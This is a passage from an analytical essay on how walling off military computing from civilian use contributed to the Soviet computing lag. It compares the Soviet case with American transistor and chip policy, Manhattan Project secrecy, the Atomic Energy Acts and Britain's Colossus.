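In an interview now in an archive at George Washington University, the only date Gelb mentioned was his return to the newspaper in 1981. In this version, the American children were three-year-olds. Ogarkov was only beginning to install computers in the ministry, and he said that Soviet recruits took years to learn to use them because they had never used one. He also openly gave the political reason, which was that the leaders were afraid of computers because information would spread without the government's approval.

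RealClearWorld's *Reagan's Cold War Victory a Myth* (2011) gives a version that dates the talk to March 1983, calls it mostly off the record and quotes Ogarkov as saying, "The Cold War is over, and you have won." The text probably comes from Gelb's *The Forgotten Cold War* (2011), which the Daily Beast had published three days earlier. The line about having won is much blunter than anything in the 1992 passage and may have been added in retelling.

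No Soviet record confirms any of these versions. Ogarkov was still alive when the column appeared and could have denied it, though he may never have seen it. The detail about children is doubtful, because home computers of the early 1980s were expensive and worked by typed commands, which hardly suited a three-year-old. Ogarkov may have exaggerated to make his point, or Gelb may have had the computers of a later decade in mind when he recalled the conversation.

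His published work partly supports Gelb's account. The 1984 article shows that he thought electronics were transforming conventional war. He described the balance of forces quite differently in public. FitzGerald quotes him in 1983 on a "balance of forces on a regional, European, and global scale", though that same year he supposedly told Gelb that the Soviet Union could not match American weapons for a generation or two. A chief of staff would hardly have admitted that in print, so the contradiction does not discredit Gelb. But the most interesting part of the account, that Soviet weapons were poor because Soviet society could not be trusted with computers, rests on Gelb's memory alone.

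If Ogarkov did say it, he reached much the same conclusion as Ding and Dafoe did forty years later. The remark about recruits is particularly close to their argument, since an army can order a computer from a secret institute but recruits its soldiers from the general population.

### A few large computers or many small ones

The Soviet military did best with computers that did one job at a fixed site. The first Soviet interception of a ballistic missile warhead, in March 1961, depended on a single special machine. In a 1972 estimate that Leese quotes, American intelligence called Soviet air defence "formidable" and judged that the space-surveillance network could track satellites and probably help to intercept them.

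These systems suited a closed sector because a small group of designers could build each one for a single customer, who knew what he wanted and could insist on the best parts and pay whatever they cost. Wellman, an American Marine officer who specialised in information systems, writes that the Soviets matched Western military technology only through an all-out effort on a specialised project. He puts the general Soviet lag in computing at 10 to 15 years, based on estimates made in 1985.

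Dedicated computers did not guarantee success. According to the same American estimate, the Soviet missile-warning network had only a negligible capability and no prospect of becoming effective against a major attack. The wording sounds more like a description of missile defence, and Leese may have confused the two. Either reading complicates a simple division between tasks with few computers and tasks with many. Stopping hundreds of warheads is much harder than hitting one at a test range, and the Americans had not managed it either.

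A strong air-defence network did not prevent bad decisions either. In September 1983 Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner that they had mistaken for an American reconnaissance aircraft, killing everyone on board. That autumn the Soviet satellite warning system also gave false alarms of American missile launches. American systems could fail in similar ways. In 1979 somebody at the North American air-defence command mistakenly entered data from a simulated attack, and the computer sent out a warning as if the attack were real.

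The American weapons that worried Ogarkov used computers differently. The US Navy had begun early, after Japanese suicide attacks in the Second World War convinced it that people working by hand could not manage air defence against jets. It put computers on ships to track aircraft and linked the ships to one another. By the early 1980s the Air Force and the Army were buying vehicles and missiles, each with its own electronics, including the F-15 fighter, which could attack aircraft beyond the pilot's sight, the Apache helicopter, which carried laser-guided missiles, and the Maverick anti-tank missile.

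The price of chips matters for such equipment. A missile-defence centre can afford a computer at almost any price because it buys only a few, but an army that wants to fire guided missiles in large numbers destroys a set of electronics with every shot. The director of the Novosibirsk institute complained that Soviet microprocessors cost ten times as much as foreign ones. If that was true, the difference would have affected guided munitions far more than missile defence. Soviet chip plants also lacked the millions of civilian customers whose orders helped American plants pay for better production.

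Commanding troops in the field also requires large numbers of computers, programs that can exchange data, and soldiers who know how to use them. The Soviet forces had trouble with this even at the highest level, where their air-defence, missile-defence and space-surveillance networks developed separately. The Americans started from a similar position, but after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 showed that their command systems could not share data, they began to join them into a worldwide system. They did this imperfectly, but they had made sharing data an aim years before the ARPANET existed.

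Supply is perhaps the best case for the theory. An army tracks fuel, shells and spare parts much as a large company tracks its stock, and can use much the same machines and programs. From the 1970s the Ministry of Defence bought ES EVM computers for ordinary administration, so it depended on the same industry as civilian offices and had the same lag behind IBM.

The evidence for this half of the comparison is less direct than for air defence. It consists of chip costs, the ministry's computer purchases, and what senior officers feared and said. It gives good reason to think that Soviet divisions were short of computers, but it does not measure how many guided weapons they had or how quickly their commanders could use a radar report. NATO and the Warsaw Pact never fought each other, so no battle between them can settle the question.

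The timing fits the theory better. In the 1950s and 1960s, when defence customers used most of the computer hours, the Soviet Union built hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles and reached rough nuclear parity with the United States. Nuclear weapons are a narrow technology, and the calculations for them needed only a few powerful computers. Ogarkov still claimed nuclear equality in 1985, but by then the shortage of computers elsewhere was limiting the weapons he thought mattered most.

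This pattern would look much the same if bad planning or poor factories, rather than secrecy, were the reason civilian industry was weak.

### Doctrine ahead of equipment

By the 1980s Soviet officers were thinking about computers' effect on war as hard as anyone. This seems to go against Ding and Dafoe, since an army cut off from a strong computer industry might be expected to understand computers poorly. FitzGerald (1996), in *Russian Views on Electronic and Information Warfare*, suggests that Soviet officers were "perhaps the first" to claim, early in that decade, that warfare was going through another revolution. The General Staff had also put much work into planning large conventional operations. Between 1977 and 1986 a team led by one of its officers, Andrian Danilevich, wrote and revised the *Strategy of Deep Operations*, a top-secret three-volume study that served as the basic reference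 for Soviet planners.

American analysts learned from the Soviet theorists. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, a small group under Andrew Marshall that compared American and Soviet forces, studied Ogarkov's writings, according to *On the referendum #31*, a blog post by the British political adviser Dominic Cummings. In 1992, after the Gulf War had shown what some of the new weapons could do, the office produced an influential report, *The Military-Technical Revolution*. Cummings thinks Ogarkov understood the use of the Pentagon's technology more deeply than the Pentagon did.

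That is probably too generous to the Soviets. Cummings is mainly interested in how bureaucracies resist new ideas, and the story fits that interest. The US Army published its AirLand Battle doctrine in 1982, two years before Ogarkov's Victory Day article. The doctrine set out how ground forces would meet the first Soviet wave while aircraft attacked the waves behind it. The Soviets seem to have been ahead in explaining how the new weapons would change war as a whole, but the Americans were at least level with them in working out what particular units should do with those weapons.

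Ding and Dafoe also argue that people can foresee very little of what a general-purpose technology will do to war. The predictions about electric rays support this, as does an American ordnance engineer's remark in 1892 that probably nobody during the Civil War, thirty years earlier, could have imagined what electricity would become. Ogarkov foresaw much more, but by the time he took over the General Staff, the Soviet armed forces had used electronic computers for about 25 years, and he could watch the Americans demonstrate the weapons he wrote about.

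Seeing early how a technology will change war takes fewer resources than building the equipment. An officer can work out the consequences of guided weapons from foreign journals and a war game, without a domestic chip industry. Similarly, the tsarist navy jammed Japanese radios in 1904, but ten years later the army went into battle at Tannenberg with 25 telephones. Having the idea early did not help the tsarist or Soviet forces supply the equipment widely. It may have made things worse for the Soviet officers concerned, since Ogarkov understood what his forces were missing and lost his post after asking for it.

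## How much of the Soviet computing lag the separation explains

Soviet civilian industry might have been short of computers even if the armed forces had kept no secrets and taken no machines for themselves. Factory planning, the Western embargo, rivalry between ministries and poor components all held back Soviet computing, and any one of them could have left the armed forces with a weak computer industry to draw on. How much separating military from civilian computing added to the lag depends partly on when the lag grew.

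The Soviet lag in computing was small at first. Chan (2015), in *Fallen Behind*, an essay on Soviet science and the state, puts the MESM four years behind the first American computers, or nearer six counting from the ENIAC, which the US Army had working in 1945. By the mid-1980s, according to a source Chan cites, Soviet physicists were using machines comparable to the CDC 6600, which American scientists had used twenty years before. Wellman estimated the lag in 1985 at 10 to 15 years. So the lag roughly tripled, but the separation was strictest in the early 1950s, when the lag was smallest. Either other causes produced most of the lag or the effects of the separation took decades to appear.

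### The rival explanations

Each explanation would lead one to expect something different:

- Planning: Planners rewarded gross output, so managers had little reason to adopt better methods. Factories would have ignored computers even when they could get them.
- The embargo: CoCom kept the best Western machines out. The lag would have narrowed when Western governments relaxed the controls in the 1970s.
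- Ministry rivalry: Agencies hoarded parts and designs, as Peters argues. There would have been duplicated and incompatible machines inside the defence sector as well as outside it.
- Component manufacture: Soviet plants could not make good chips cheaply. The lag would have been worst in products that needed large numbers of chips.
- Institutions hostile to experiment: Officials in Moscow decided what engineers could try. The Soviet Union would have copied well and invented badly.
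- The civil-military wall: Secrecy and priority kept civilians away from machines and designs. Civilian computing would have lagged well behind military computing, and new uses would have suffered before hardware did.

Most of these things happened to some degree, so it takes more than a list to separate the causes.

There is good evidence that planning contributed to the lag. Chan explains that the state paid bonuses on the gross value of a factory's output, which included the cost of everything the factory used up. A manager who saved steel therefore made his results look worse, and a factory that raised its output got a higher target the next time. Wellman illustrates another motive with an invented plant manager, who reports 12% of his raw materials as unusable, has his workers turn them into raincoats and shopping bags to sell, and resists a computer system that would expose him. These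 motives did not come from security rules, and they fit the poor response to Malinovsky's letters about the Dnepr.

But the same planning system could produce huge quantities of standard goods. Chan reports that by the 1980s the Soviet Union was making 80% more steel and 78% more cement than the United States. A factory can use steel without changing how it works, but it benefits from a computer only if it does change, and Soviet managers were punished for changing. Planning therefore did most harm to general-purpose technologies. The separation would have done the same, so the contrast with steel does not show whether planning or the separation held computing back.

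Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, blames the Soviet lag on institutions "inhospitable to exploration". Frey, who studies AI and work at Oxford, writes that engineers in Silicon Valley moved between start-ups that tried many ideas at once, while officials in Moscow directed everything at Zelenograd. Drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek, he also argues that the planners' main difficulty was gathering local knowledge rather than processing data.

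Frey also argues that centralised systems are good at catching up with known technology and weak at the frontier. This does not quite fit Soviet computing, which kept falling behind even after the industry chose to catch up by following IBM. Japan, which Frey describes as refining Western products, did much better. The Soviet Union also led the world for a time in space, with Sputnik and Yuri Gagarin's flight. Having a fixed goal, such as putting a satellite in orbit, may have mattered more than whether anybody had reached it before.

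Frey's other examples suggest that part of the lag reflected an American lead that other rich countries could not match either. By his account, France, where planners set targets for industry, and Italy, which had large state-owned companies, also did badly when computers arrived, though neither had a command economy.

Chan puts the military first among the causes of the lag, but combines two claims. The first is that defence research used up people and money. The anti-missile institute alone reportedly had 10,000 scientists. The second is that excessive classification kept inventions inside the laboratories. Only the second concerns the separation, since an equally large defence sector that published its designs would have employed the same scientists. The size of the burden is also uncertain. Chan attributes two-thirds of industrial production to the military-industrial complex, but shortly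 afterwards says that about 40% of production was related to defence.

### Bombs, rockets and allies

The Soviet nuclear and space programmes succeeded under the same secrecy, so secrecy alone did not prevent good engineering. But these programmes also avoided most of the other obstacles that computing faced. The atomic project had special powers, so ordinary planning, rival ministries and shortages of parts hardly restrained it. Its success is evidence against a lack of talent as the explanation. It is also evidence against the embargo as a decisive cause, since the West was not exporting bomb technology, but it does little to distinguish between the remaining explanations.

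The programmes also had few users, so their success did not depend on thousands of factory managers finding a use for the technology. Even so, Wellman thought that the country's weakness in computing affected the military and space programmes to some extent, and that the leadership would have welcomed better Western machines for them too.

Eastern Europe should provide a cleaner test, because the Soviet Union's allies had similar planning and faced the same embargo but carried less of the military burden. If separation was the main cause of the Soviet lag, their civilian computing should have pulled ahead. East Germany was already copying an IBM System/360 model when it joined the ES EVM programme, which suggests some advantage. But five allies joined the programme in 1968, and none had a computer line strong enough to make joining unnecessary. The comparison becomes much less useful after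 January 1969, when allied factories also had to meet Soviet military requirements. A proper test would need figures for the early 1960s on how many computers each country had and who used them. The available evidence weighs slightly against separation as the main cause.

### How the transistor stayed open

The American armed forces also paid for much of their country's early computing. Mowery's *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (2011) cites at least nineteen government-funded projects that produced computers between 1945 and 1955. Federal money covered 59% of the computer research of seven large companies, including IBM, from 1949 to 1959. Military funding therefore did not prevent a strong civilian industry from developing.

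The two countries handled the results differently. Mowery writes that from the beginning the American services tried to share technical information widely with industry and academia, because they thought a large industry would be needed to develop and use computers. In October 1945, before the army had finished with the ENIAC, its Ballistic Research Laboratory was already discussing how to declassify the machine's logic and operation completely. John von Neumann's report on the ENIAC's successor circulated so widely that army lawyers ruled the report's basic ideas unpatentable.

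The transistor, the small switch that replaced the vacuum tube, came closer to being kept secret. Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, invented it in December 1947 without direct military funding. The army was paying for similar research at Purdue University, and Bell's managers worried that the services would classify the invention. According to PBS's *Telling the Military* (1999), Ralph Bown of Bell Labs demonstrated it to officers in June 1948, a week before he was due to show it to the press. He deliberately did not ask for permission, so anyone who wanted secrecy would have to bring it up. Some officers thought the services should keep the transistor secret until they understood what it could do, but nobody acted.

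In a story Mowery quotes, William Shockley, one of the transistor's inventors, took Harold Zahl of the Army Signal Corps aside after a demonstration in June and asked whether the Purdue group had already found the same effect and the military had marked it top secret. Zahl said no. On 30 June Bell Labs held a press conference where reporters heard a radio that ran on transistors, according to PBS's *The Big Announcement*.

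Transistor technology then spread in stages. In September 1951 Bell Labs held a five-day symposium with the military services for about 300 people. Bell Telephone Record's *1951 Transistor Symposium* (1951) calls the material "restricted" and says that everyone attending was an American citizen or had clearance from the services. The military nevertheless paid to distribute 3,000 copies of the proceedings. Morgan McMahon, a Hughes Aircraft engineer who attended, recalls in *The Great Transistor Symposium of 1951* (1990) that Bell kept its manufacturing secrets for companies that bought a patent licence.

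Those companies had their own meeting in April 1952. The Computer History Museum's *1952* reports that more than 100 representatives of 40 companies attended, and that each company had paid $25,000. They spent nine days on the technology and visited the transistor plant in Allentown, Pennsylvania. McMahon remembers the fee as being for the 1951 meeting, but Mowery and the museum both connect it with the 1952 one. Much of what the companies learned soon went out of date because it concerned an early type of transistor.

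AT&T had its own reasons to share its transistor technology. Jack Morton, who led transistor development at Bell Labs, argued that the company would benefit from advances made elsewhere. The Justice Department's 1949 antitrust suit also gave AT&T reason not to profit too visibly from a monopoly. After the settlement in 1956, the company licensed its semiconductor patents to anyone at nominal rates. The openness was therefore partly due to a private company owning the invention and being able to announce it publicly. In the Soviet Union, deputy director Panov had to petition the authorities in 1954 to let people say that Soviet computers existed.

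### Who bought the chips

For more than a decade after the transistor appeared, the American government was the semiconductor industry's most important customer. History of Computer Communications' *The Transistor* puts the government's share of all semiconductor shipments at 38% in 1955 and 48% in 1960. The integrated circuit went on sale in 1961, and in 1962 the government bought every one sold. Mowery gives total sales and the government's share for later years, and the last two columns apply those shares to the totals.

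| Year | US sales of integrated circuits ($ million) | Government share | Government purchases ($ million) | Other purchases ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 100% | 4 | 0 |
| 1965 | 79 | 55% | 43 | 36 |
| 1969 | 413 | 36% | 149 | 264 |
| 1974 | 1,204 | 20% | 241 | 963 |
| 1978 | 2,080 | 10% | 208 | 1,872 |

The government's share of chip purchases fell by nine-tenths, but its purchases grew about fiftyfold. Civilian buyers made chips cheaper without taking them away from the armed forces, since each doubling of the total number produced cut the cost of early devices by 20 to 30%.

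The same rule gives a rough idea of what the Soviet Union lost by having few civilian customers. At American rates of improvement, if Soviet plants had made about 90 to 1,300 times fewer microprocessors, that would account for the tenfold price difference that Nesterikhin complained of. This is only an illustration, because Soviet prices did not reliably follow costs and the American rates come from an earlier period. But it suggests that weak component manufacture was partly a result of weak civilian demand.

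Computers followed a similar course. When IBM decided to put its 650 model into full production, it expected to sell 250, including 50 to the federal government, but it sold 1,800. Government orders helped persuade IBM to start production, and it was then free to sell the same machine to anyone. By 1966 the federal government had no more than 10% of the computers installed in the United States.

The American services also used their buying power to make companies share designs and manufacturing knowledge. A company that sold them a chip had to find a second American producer that could make an identical one. The Soviet ministry that built the STRELA, by contrast, had not shared its memory tubes.

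These comparisons suggest that the separation was a cause, but they also support Frey's argument. New companies received only 22% of federal semiconductor research contracts in 1959, yet made 63% of the industry's sales. One of them, Texas Instruments, developed the integrated circuit largely with its own money, attracted by the prospect of military orders. Declassifying Soviet designs would not have created a similar company in the Soviet Union. The United States also had private ownership, antitrust law and a large business market, so secrecy cannot explain the whole difference between the two countries.

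### Sharing without a customer

The same American history supports Stowsky's (2004) case, in *Secrets to shield or share*, for sharing military research. The best evidence for his case is that the advantage passed to the civilian side. By the 1970s, chips made to military specifications often performed worse than commercial ones, although they could withstand more heat and vibration.

The Pentagon tried to close this gap with its Very High Speed Integrated Circuit programme, which began in 1980. The Pentagon planned to spend a little over 200 million dollars in six years but spent nearly 900 million in ten. Mowery judges that the programme failed to meet its objectives. Stowsky's earlier essay *The Dual-Use Dilemma*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, credits it with moderate success in military applications. The essay's main criticism is that manufacturers built entirely separate production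 lines for the military versions. Military and civilian technology could thus separate in an open economy, without much secrecy, because the military was paying and had special requirements.

The Clinton administration's Technology Reinvestment Project, launched in 1993, tried to avoid this. Defence companies had to apply with commercial companies or universities and pay at least half the costs themselves, and industry helped to choose the research. Stowsky thought the project had made real progress, but that nobody could yet tell whether it had sped up commercial technology. Its officials still had to justify each project by its military value, which pushed them back towards military products.

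The integrated circuit is therefore better evidence for him than the project is. He attributes its spread to the Defense Department and the space agency NASA, which guaranteed a market at premium prices. This implies that publishing military designs would have solved only part of the Soviet problem. Somebody also had to place large orders, pay for early failures and let the maker sell to others. The Soviet armed forces did the first two for the machines they wanted, but rarely let the makers sell to others.

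### Buying and stealing Western designs

The Soviet Union could also get around its weak civilian industry by taking technology from abroad. CoCom, which had embargoed more than 500 items, was supposed to prevent this, but Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, describe weak enforcement. Of CoCom's 17 members, only the United States controlled what buyers did with goods after the first sale. The early lists even included typewriters, while governments mostly overlooked evasions involving important equipment. Leese recounts that Britain used exceptions in the rules to sell computers.

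During détente the Americans loosened their own controls. In March 1974 Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, raised the computing speed at which a sale needed a special licence. In return, Western inspectors could live in the Soviet Union, visit the machines and reduce their power if it exceeded the agreed limit. A 1973 report by the research organisation Rand had concluded that purchases, smuggling and espionage were narrowing the computer gap. Leese says other data contradicted this. If the embargo had been the main cause of the lag, the lag should have shrunk greatly and lastingly in the 1970s, but it was still 10 to 15 years in 1985.

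Soviet theft of Western industrial secrets was extensive and dated back to at least the 1920s. Eugene Poteat, a former senior CIA official, claimed that after the Second World War Soviet spies took "virtually all" the West's defence technology secrets. Nobody could verify this, and Poteat, who had spent his career on the opposing side, was not a neutral source.

Smuggling could improve a particular weapon. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied the Soviet Union with computer-controlled machine tools that CoCom had banned. The Norwegian trade ministry recorded them as spare parts for a civilian plant, and the Japanese ministry recorded them as older models that the ban did not cover. The suppliers also updated the software in the Soviet Union between 1982 and 1984. The tools helped make Soviet submarines quieter and so harder for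 the US Navy to find.

Copying helped computing as a whole much less. Galeev and Sastry found in Soviet archives that agencies often bid against one another for the same foreign machines. A truck plant, military factories, the state tourism agency Intourist and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all pursue the same IBM computer. Industrial ministries asked several intelligence agencies to get them identical models. This fits the ministry-rivalry explanation, in which military secrecy plays almost no part.

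Engineers also learn little from a stolen computer about how to manufacture one. An American panel under J. Fred Bucy concluded in 1976 that taking finished goods apart was an ineffective way to acquire a technology. It worried more that the Soviets would learn by operating and maintaining advanced equipment, and advised the government to control know-how as well as goods. Soviet industry had few foreign engineers to teach it. Galeev and Sastry name Alfred Sarant, who helped to found Zelenograd, and his friend Joel Barr as rare exceptions.

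Each copy also began with a machine already on sale in the West, so the original was usually out of date by the time Soviet factories could produce it in quantity. This made the industry dependent on further imports. Chan cites a 1986 estimate by an American intelligence office that, without Western technology, Soviet output would fall by 25% for simple semiconductor devices, 75% for small and medium-scale integrated circuits, and more than 90% for the most complex circuits. An intelligence office studying an adversary's dependence might exaggerate it, but the pattern is credible, since complex chips require the most manufacturing experience.

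Leese suggests that the Soviets cut back their own computer development because the West seemed willing to sell. The hope of buying Western machines may have reinforced that decision, but the government had settled on IBM's design by the end of 1969, before the main relaxation of Western export controls.

Galeev and Sastry still conclude that, for practical purposes, the CoCom embargo worked. It could work despite the smuggling because a spy can bring home one computer but not the ten thousand that a country's offices would need. The embargo probably explains some of the shortage, but it cannot explain why factories made little use of the computers they already had.

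### What the wall accounts for

In the 1950s the separation was probably the largest single cause of the lag in civilian use, although a shortage of machines would have limited that use anyway. Managers' indifference to computers hardly mattered while factories could not buy them.

The separation explains much less of the lag from the mid-1960s on. Some factories were using computers for management by then, and in the 1970s most ES EVM machines went to buyers other than the Ministry of Defence. The lag persisted, mostly for reasons other than secrecy. The separation still had an indirect effect, because the country had lost perhaps a decade in which civilians could have learned to use computers and chip plants could have found more customers.

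A fair guess is that the separation explains about a quarter of the Soviet computing lag in the mid-1980s, or 2.5 to 5 years of a 10 to 20 year lag. Anything from a tenth to two-fifths would be defensible, because nobody has measured the share and the estimate rests on comparisons between countries that differed in many other ways. It is much safer to say that the separation explains a significant part of the lag but less than half.

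Even an exact percentage would be somewhat misleading, because the causes reinforced one another. Opening the military laboratories in 1955 without changing how planners rewarded factories would have helped scientists a good deal but factories very little. Changing the rewards while the armed forces still took most of the machines would have left managers wanting computers they could not get.

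## Walled-off technologies in the United States and Britain

The United States and Britain also kept technologies from their own civilians, sometimes for decades. Neither country had a planned economy or faced an embargo on foreign machines, so these cases show the effects of compartmentalisation alone more directly.

### Atomic energy: secrecy before the Army

Scientists were the first to keep atomic research secret. In February 1939, about two months after German chemists had split the uranium atom, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist at Columbia University, began asking colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to hold back their results. That first attempt failed, but by June 1940 a committee of American scientists was reviewing papers on fission before journals printed them. Authors could publish later under the original date, so they kept the credit.

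Withholding the papers brought a considerable gain. Quist thinks the most important of them was one showing that carbon absorbs few neutrons, so graphite could serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons to keep a chain reaction going. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. They might have found their error if the American paper had been published.

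Withholding research from publication also revealed information. A Soviet physicist noticed how few articles on the atomic nucleus American journals were printing in 1940 and 1941, and concluded that the United States had made the subject secret.

Civilians introduced the need-to-know rule. In 1940 Vannevar Bush, head of the Carnegie Institution, persuaded President Roosevelt to set up a committee of scientists to work on weapons. The committee adopted the rule largely to convince the armed forces that professors could keep secrets. Its secretary later wrote that such rigid rules had not been necessary, though they had probably made the services more willing to share their secrets.

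The Army took over in 1942, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, enforced the rule much more strictly. His written authority was a March 1942 note, reproduced in Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data*, in which Roosevelt approved the project and demanded "absolute secrecy".

The secrecy also protected the project from other Americans. According to Wellerstein, its leaders thought that Congress could stop the project by cutting its funding or forcing a public debate, while German knowledge of it probably could not. In February 1945 Representative Albert Engel threatened to attack the budget in public unless the War Department told him what it was for. The department refused, and he backed down. Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, said in 1950 that nobody could set up such a project in peacetime, because it needed enough secrecy to keep others from interfering.

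### Did need-to-know slow the bomb?

Szilard thought that restricting discussion among American uranium researchers had set the Allies back by more than a year. In *Proposed Conversation with Bush*, notes from February 1944, Szilard (1944) complained that from the autumn of 1940 the authorities had forbidden free discussion between groups working on uranium. At Columbia, he and Enrico Fermi were studying fission while Harold Urey was studying the separation of uranium isotopes. Between them they had the facts needed to see that separated uranium would make a small bomb, but they had too little contact to put those facts together. A handful of British physicists who could talk freely reached that conclusion, and the British government told the Americans in the middle of 1941.

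In December 1945 Szilard told a Senate committee that, without the rule, the United States would most likely have had bombs before the invasion of Europe. His own dates don't support this. The delay he described lasted about nine months, from the autumn of 1940 to the middle of 1941. Subtracting that from the date of the first test, July 1945, gives October 1944, four months after the invasion. He would need to show that an earlier start would also have sped up the later work.

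In his notes, Szilard also blames things other than secrecy. The scientists had too little money until the end of 1941, and the government then hired an engineering firm that could not do the work, which he says wasted four months. His forecasts were also unreliable. He gave the diffusion plant at Oak Ridge and the large water-cooled reactors about an even chance of working, and both worked. But he wrote before anyone knew whether they would, and his complaint that secrecy kept competent people from thinking about better methods is harder to dismiss.

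The thermal diffusion plant is better evidence for Szilard's argument. The Navy began developing this method of enriching uranium before 1942, and Groves knew of its pilot plant by December 1942, but the Manhattan Project showed no interest until June 1944. Szilard testified that at least two scientists had to break the rules to get the information to Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, who then asked for it officially and recommended the method. An Army representative told senators that the resulting plant had shortened the war by a week. The gain might have been greater if the project had taken up the method eighteen months earlier, though the Navy's poor relations with the project probably contributed to the delay as much as compartmentalisation did.

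Secrecy could also be dangerous. Enriched uranium in solution can start a chain reaction if too much of it collects in one vessel. Urey told the Senate that staff at the Y-12 plant learned of this risk only because a Los Alamos scientist happened to visit. A former staff member disputed this decades later, saying that the plant had already allowed for the risk and that measurements showed the original equipment was safe.

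Groves defended the rule on grounds other than security, telling a hearing in 1954 that if he had brought the leading scientists into the whole project they would have been "frittering from one thing to another". Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, stresses that Groves saw the scientists' work as crucial but as only one of many components. Most of the project consisted of building and running enormous plants, and pipefitters could do their work just as well without knowing what the pipes were for.

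The state of the science in 1942 supports Groves's case for compartmentalisation. Martin and Halina, two scholars of the history and philosophy of science, argue in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that physicists had already published most of the necessary physics, leaving a difficult but well-defined engineering problem. Such a project can be divided into parts without losing much. Compartmentalisation probably did most harm in 1940 and 1941, when nobody yet knew which facts needed to be combined.

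Groves accepted an exception to compartmentalisation at Los Alamos, where the problem was still unsolved. Oppenheimer insisted on weekly meetings where scientists discussed one another's work, and in June 1943 he wrote a policy halfway between the free exchange the scientists wanted and Groves's rule. The Nuclear Museum describes this openness as limited to the top scientists and contained "inside the fence".

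### The spies

Secrecy did not hide the British and American bomb projects from the Soviet Union. Within days of Britain's decision in 1941 to work on a bomb, a British civil servant told Moscow about it, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*. Soviet intelligence knew of the American project before the FBI did.

The most important spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to the project with a British team. Atomic Archive's *Atomic Espionage* says he passed on detailed designs of the implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium, and some early information on the hydrogen bomb. Need-to-know rules could hardly have stopped him, because he was an expert on implosion and needed to know about it. David Greenglass, an Army machinist, and Theodore Hall, a young physicist, also passed information from Los Alamos. According to OSTI,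 the Department of Energy's office for scientific information, Hall never faced trial because the case against him depended on decoded Soviet telegrams that the government would not reveal in court.

The security officers made a serious effort. A declassified official history, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, describes one agent who worked as a hotel clerk for more than two years.

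It is less clear how much the spying helped. The Nuclear Museum says that it contributed to the Soviet bomb of 1949. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in an interview with D'Agostino (2021), says the Soviets used Fuchs's data to coordinate their research, to check their results and as a goal to reach, rather than simply following it as a blueprint. He argues that written information is rarely enough to build a bomb, which also takes skilled people and huge plants, and that access to secrets seldom explains why countries have succeeded or failed in getting one. He thinks the best case for secrecy is that it adds time and expense and so gives diplomacy a chance, an argument he finds reasonable but hard to prove.

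### The Atomic Energy Acts

After the war, War Department lawyers wrote the first bill on atomic energy. Scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge led the opposition because it gave the armed forces too much control and had harsh secrecy rules. In December 1945 Senator Brien McMahon introduced another bill, which would have freed basic science and restricted only technical information. Witnesses told the Senate that nobody could separate the two. Early in 1946, news of Soviet spying in Canada and the United States made Congress more cautious. The Act it passed that August kept civilian control but restricted nearly everything.

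The Act's main instrument was a new category, "restricted data", which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power. This information was secret from the moment somebody thought of it, without an official having to classify it, even if that person had no connection with the government. Quist points out that an inventor without a clearance could in theory produce restricted data and then not be allowed to possess it. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, treat the law as a precedent for classifying AI research.

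The Atomic Energy Commission restricted private research and publication on nuclear technology mostly by asking. In 1950 it asked *Scientific American* to cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb, and the magazine destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s, at the commission's request, four companies gave up private research on enriching uranium in centrifuges. The government took an unwilling publisher to court only once, in 1979, when *The Progressive* planned an article on the hydrogen bomb. It won a preliminary injunction but dropped the case after essentially the same information was published elsewhere.

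Industry remained almost entirely shut out for eight years. Companies could see restricted data only for defence work, apart from a few study teams that the Commission allowed from 1951, which numbered 18 by the end of 1954. In August 1954 Congress passed a new Act, because companies wanted to build power reactors and President Eisenhower wanted to share peaceful atomic technology with friendly countries. The new Act let the Commission publish information if this posed no "undue risk", whereas the 1946 Act had allowed publication only if it would not harm national security. In April 1955 the Commission began issuing permits that gave companies access to restricted data for ordinary business, and it created a limited clearance for people who needed only the less sensitive material.

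The restrictions probably delayed civilian nuclear power by a few years at most. Even without them, reactors would have had to be designed, and the government owned the plants that enriched their fuel. The Soviet Union connected a small reactor to its electricity grid in June 1954, two months before the new Act, so a closed sector could also take the first step.

Quist writes that the large declassifications between 1955 and 1978 sometimes went further than later seemed wise, and that some of the information helped other countries towards nuclear weapons more than anyone had expected. India's nuclear explosion in 1974 added to concern about this spread. In 1981 Congress let the Department of Energy restrict some of the declassified information again.

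In November 1945, a committee of Manhattan Project scientists under Richard Tolman thought that close control was probably justified if war was likely within five or ten years, but that it "would weaken us disastrously for the future", perhaps twenty years later. The predicted long-term harm has not occurred in weapon design; the Soviet experience with computers fits the forecast much better.

### Colossus

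During the Second World War, Britain secretly built an electronic computer called Colossus. Tommy Flowers, a Post Office telephone engineer, built the first one in 1943 for the codebreakers at Bletchley Park. It had about 1,600 valves and helped them find the daily settings of the German high command's teleprinter cipher. Ten were working by the end of the war.

After the war, the British government had eight of its ten Colossus codebreaking computers broken up and kept two for its codebreakers. Tommy Flowers, the engineer who designed Colossus, burned his drawings on instructions. The staff had signed the Official Secrets Act and said nothing for about thirty years, until the government released photographs in 1975. It published the main technical report only in 2000.

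The secrecy hid the fact that British codebreakers could beat such machines, which was useful as long as other governments trusted theirs. It was less effective against the Soviet Union. John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley until 1943, had given Moscow decoded messages from the same traffic, so Soviet intelligence knew that Britain could read it. He left before the first Colossus was finished.

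Flowers is said to have asked the Bank of England for a loan after the war to build a machine like Colossus, and to have been refused because the bank did not believe it would work. The work was still secret, so he could not tell the bank that he had already built ten. For decades, histories of computing credited the American ENIAC as the first large electronic computer.

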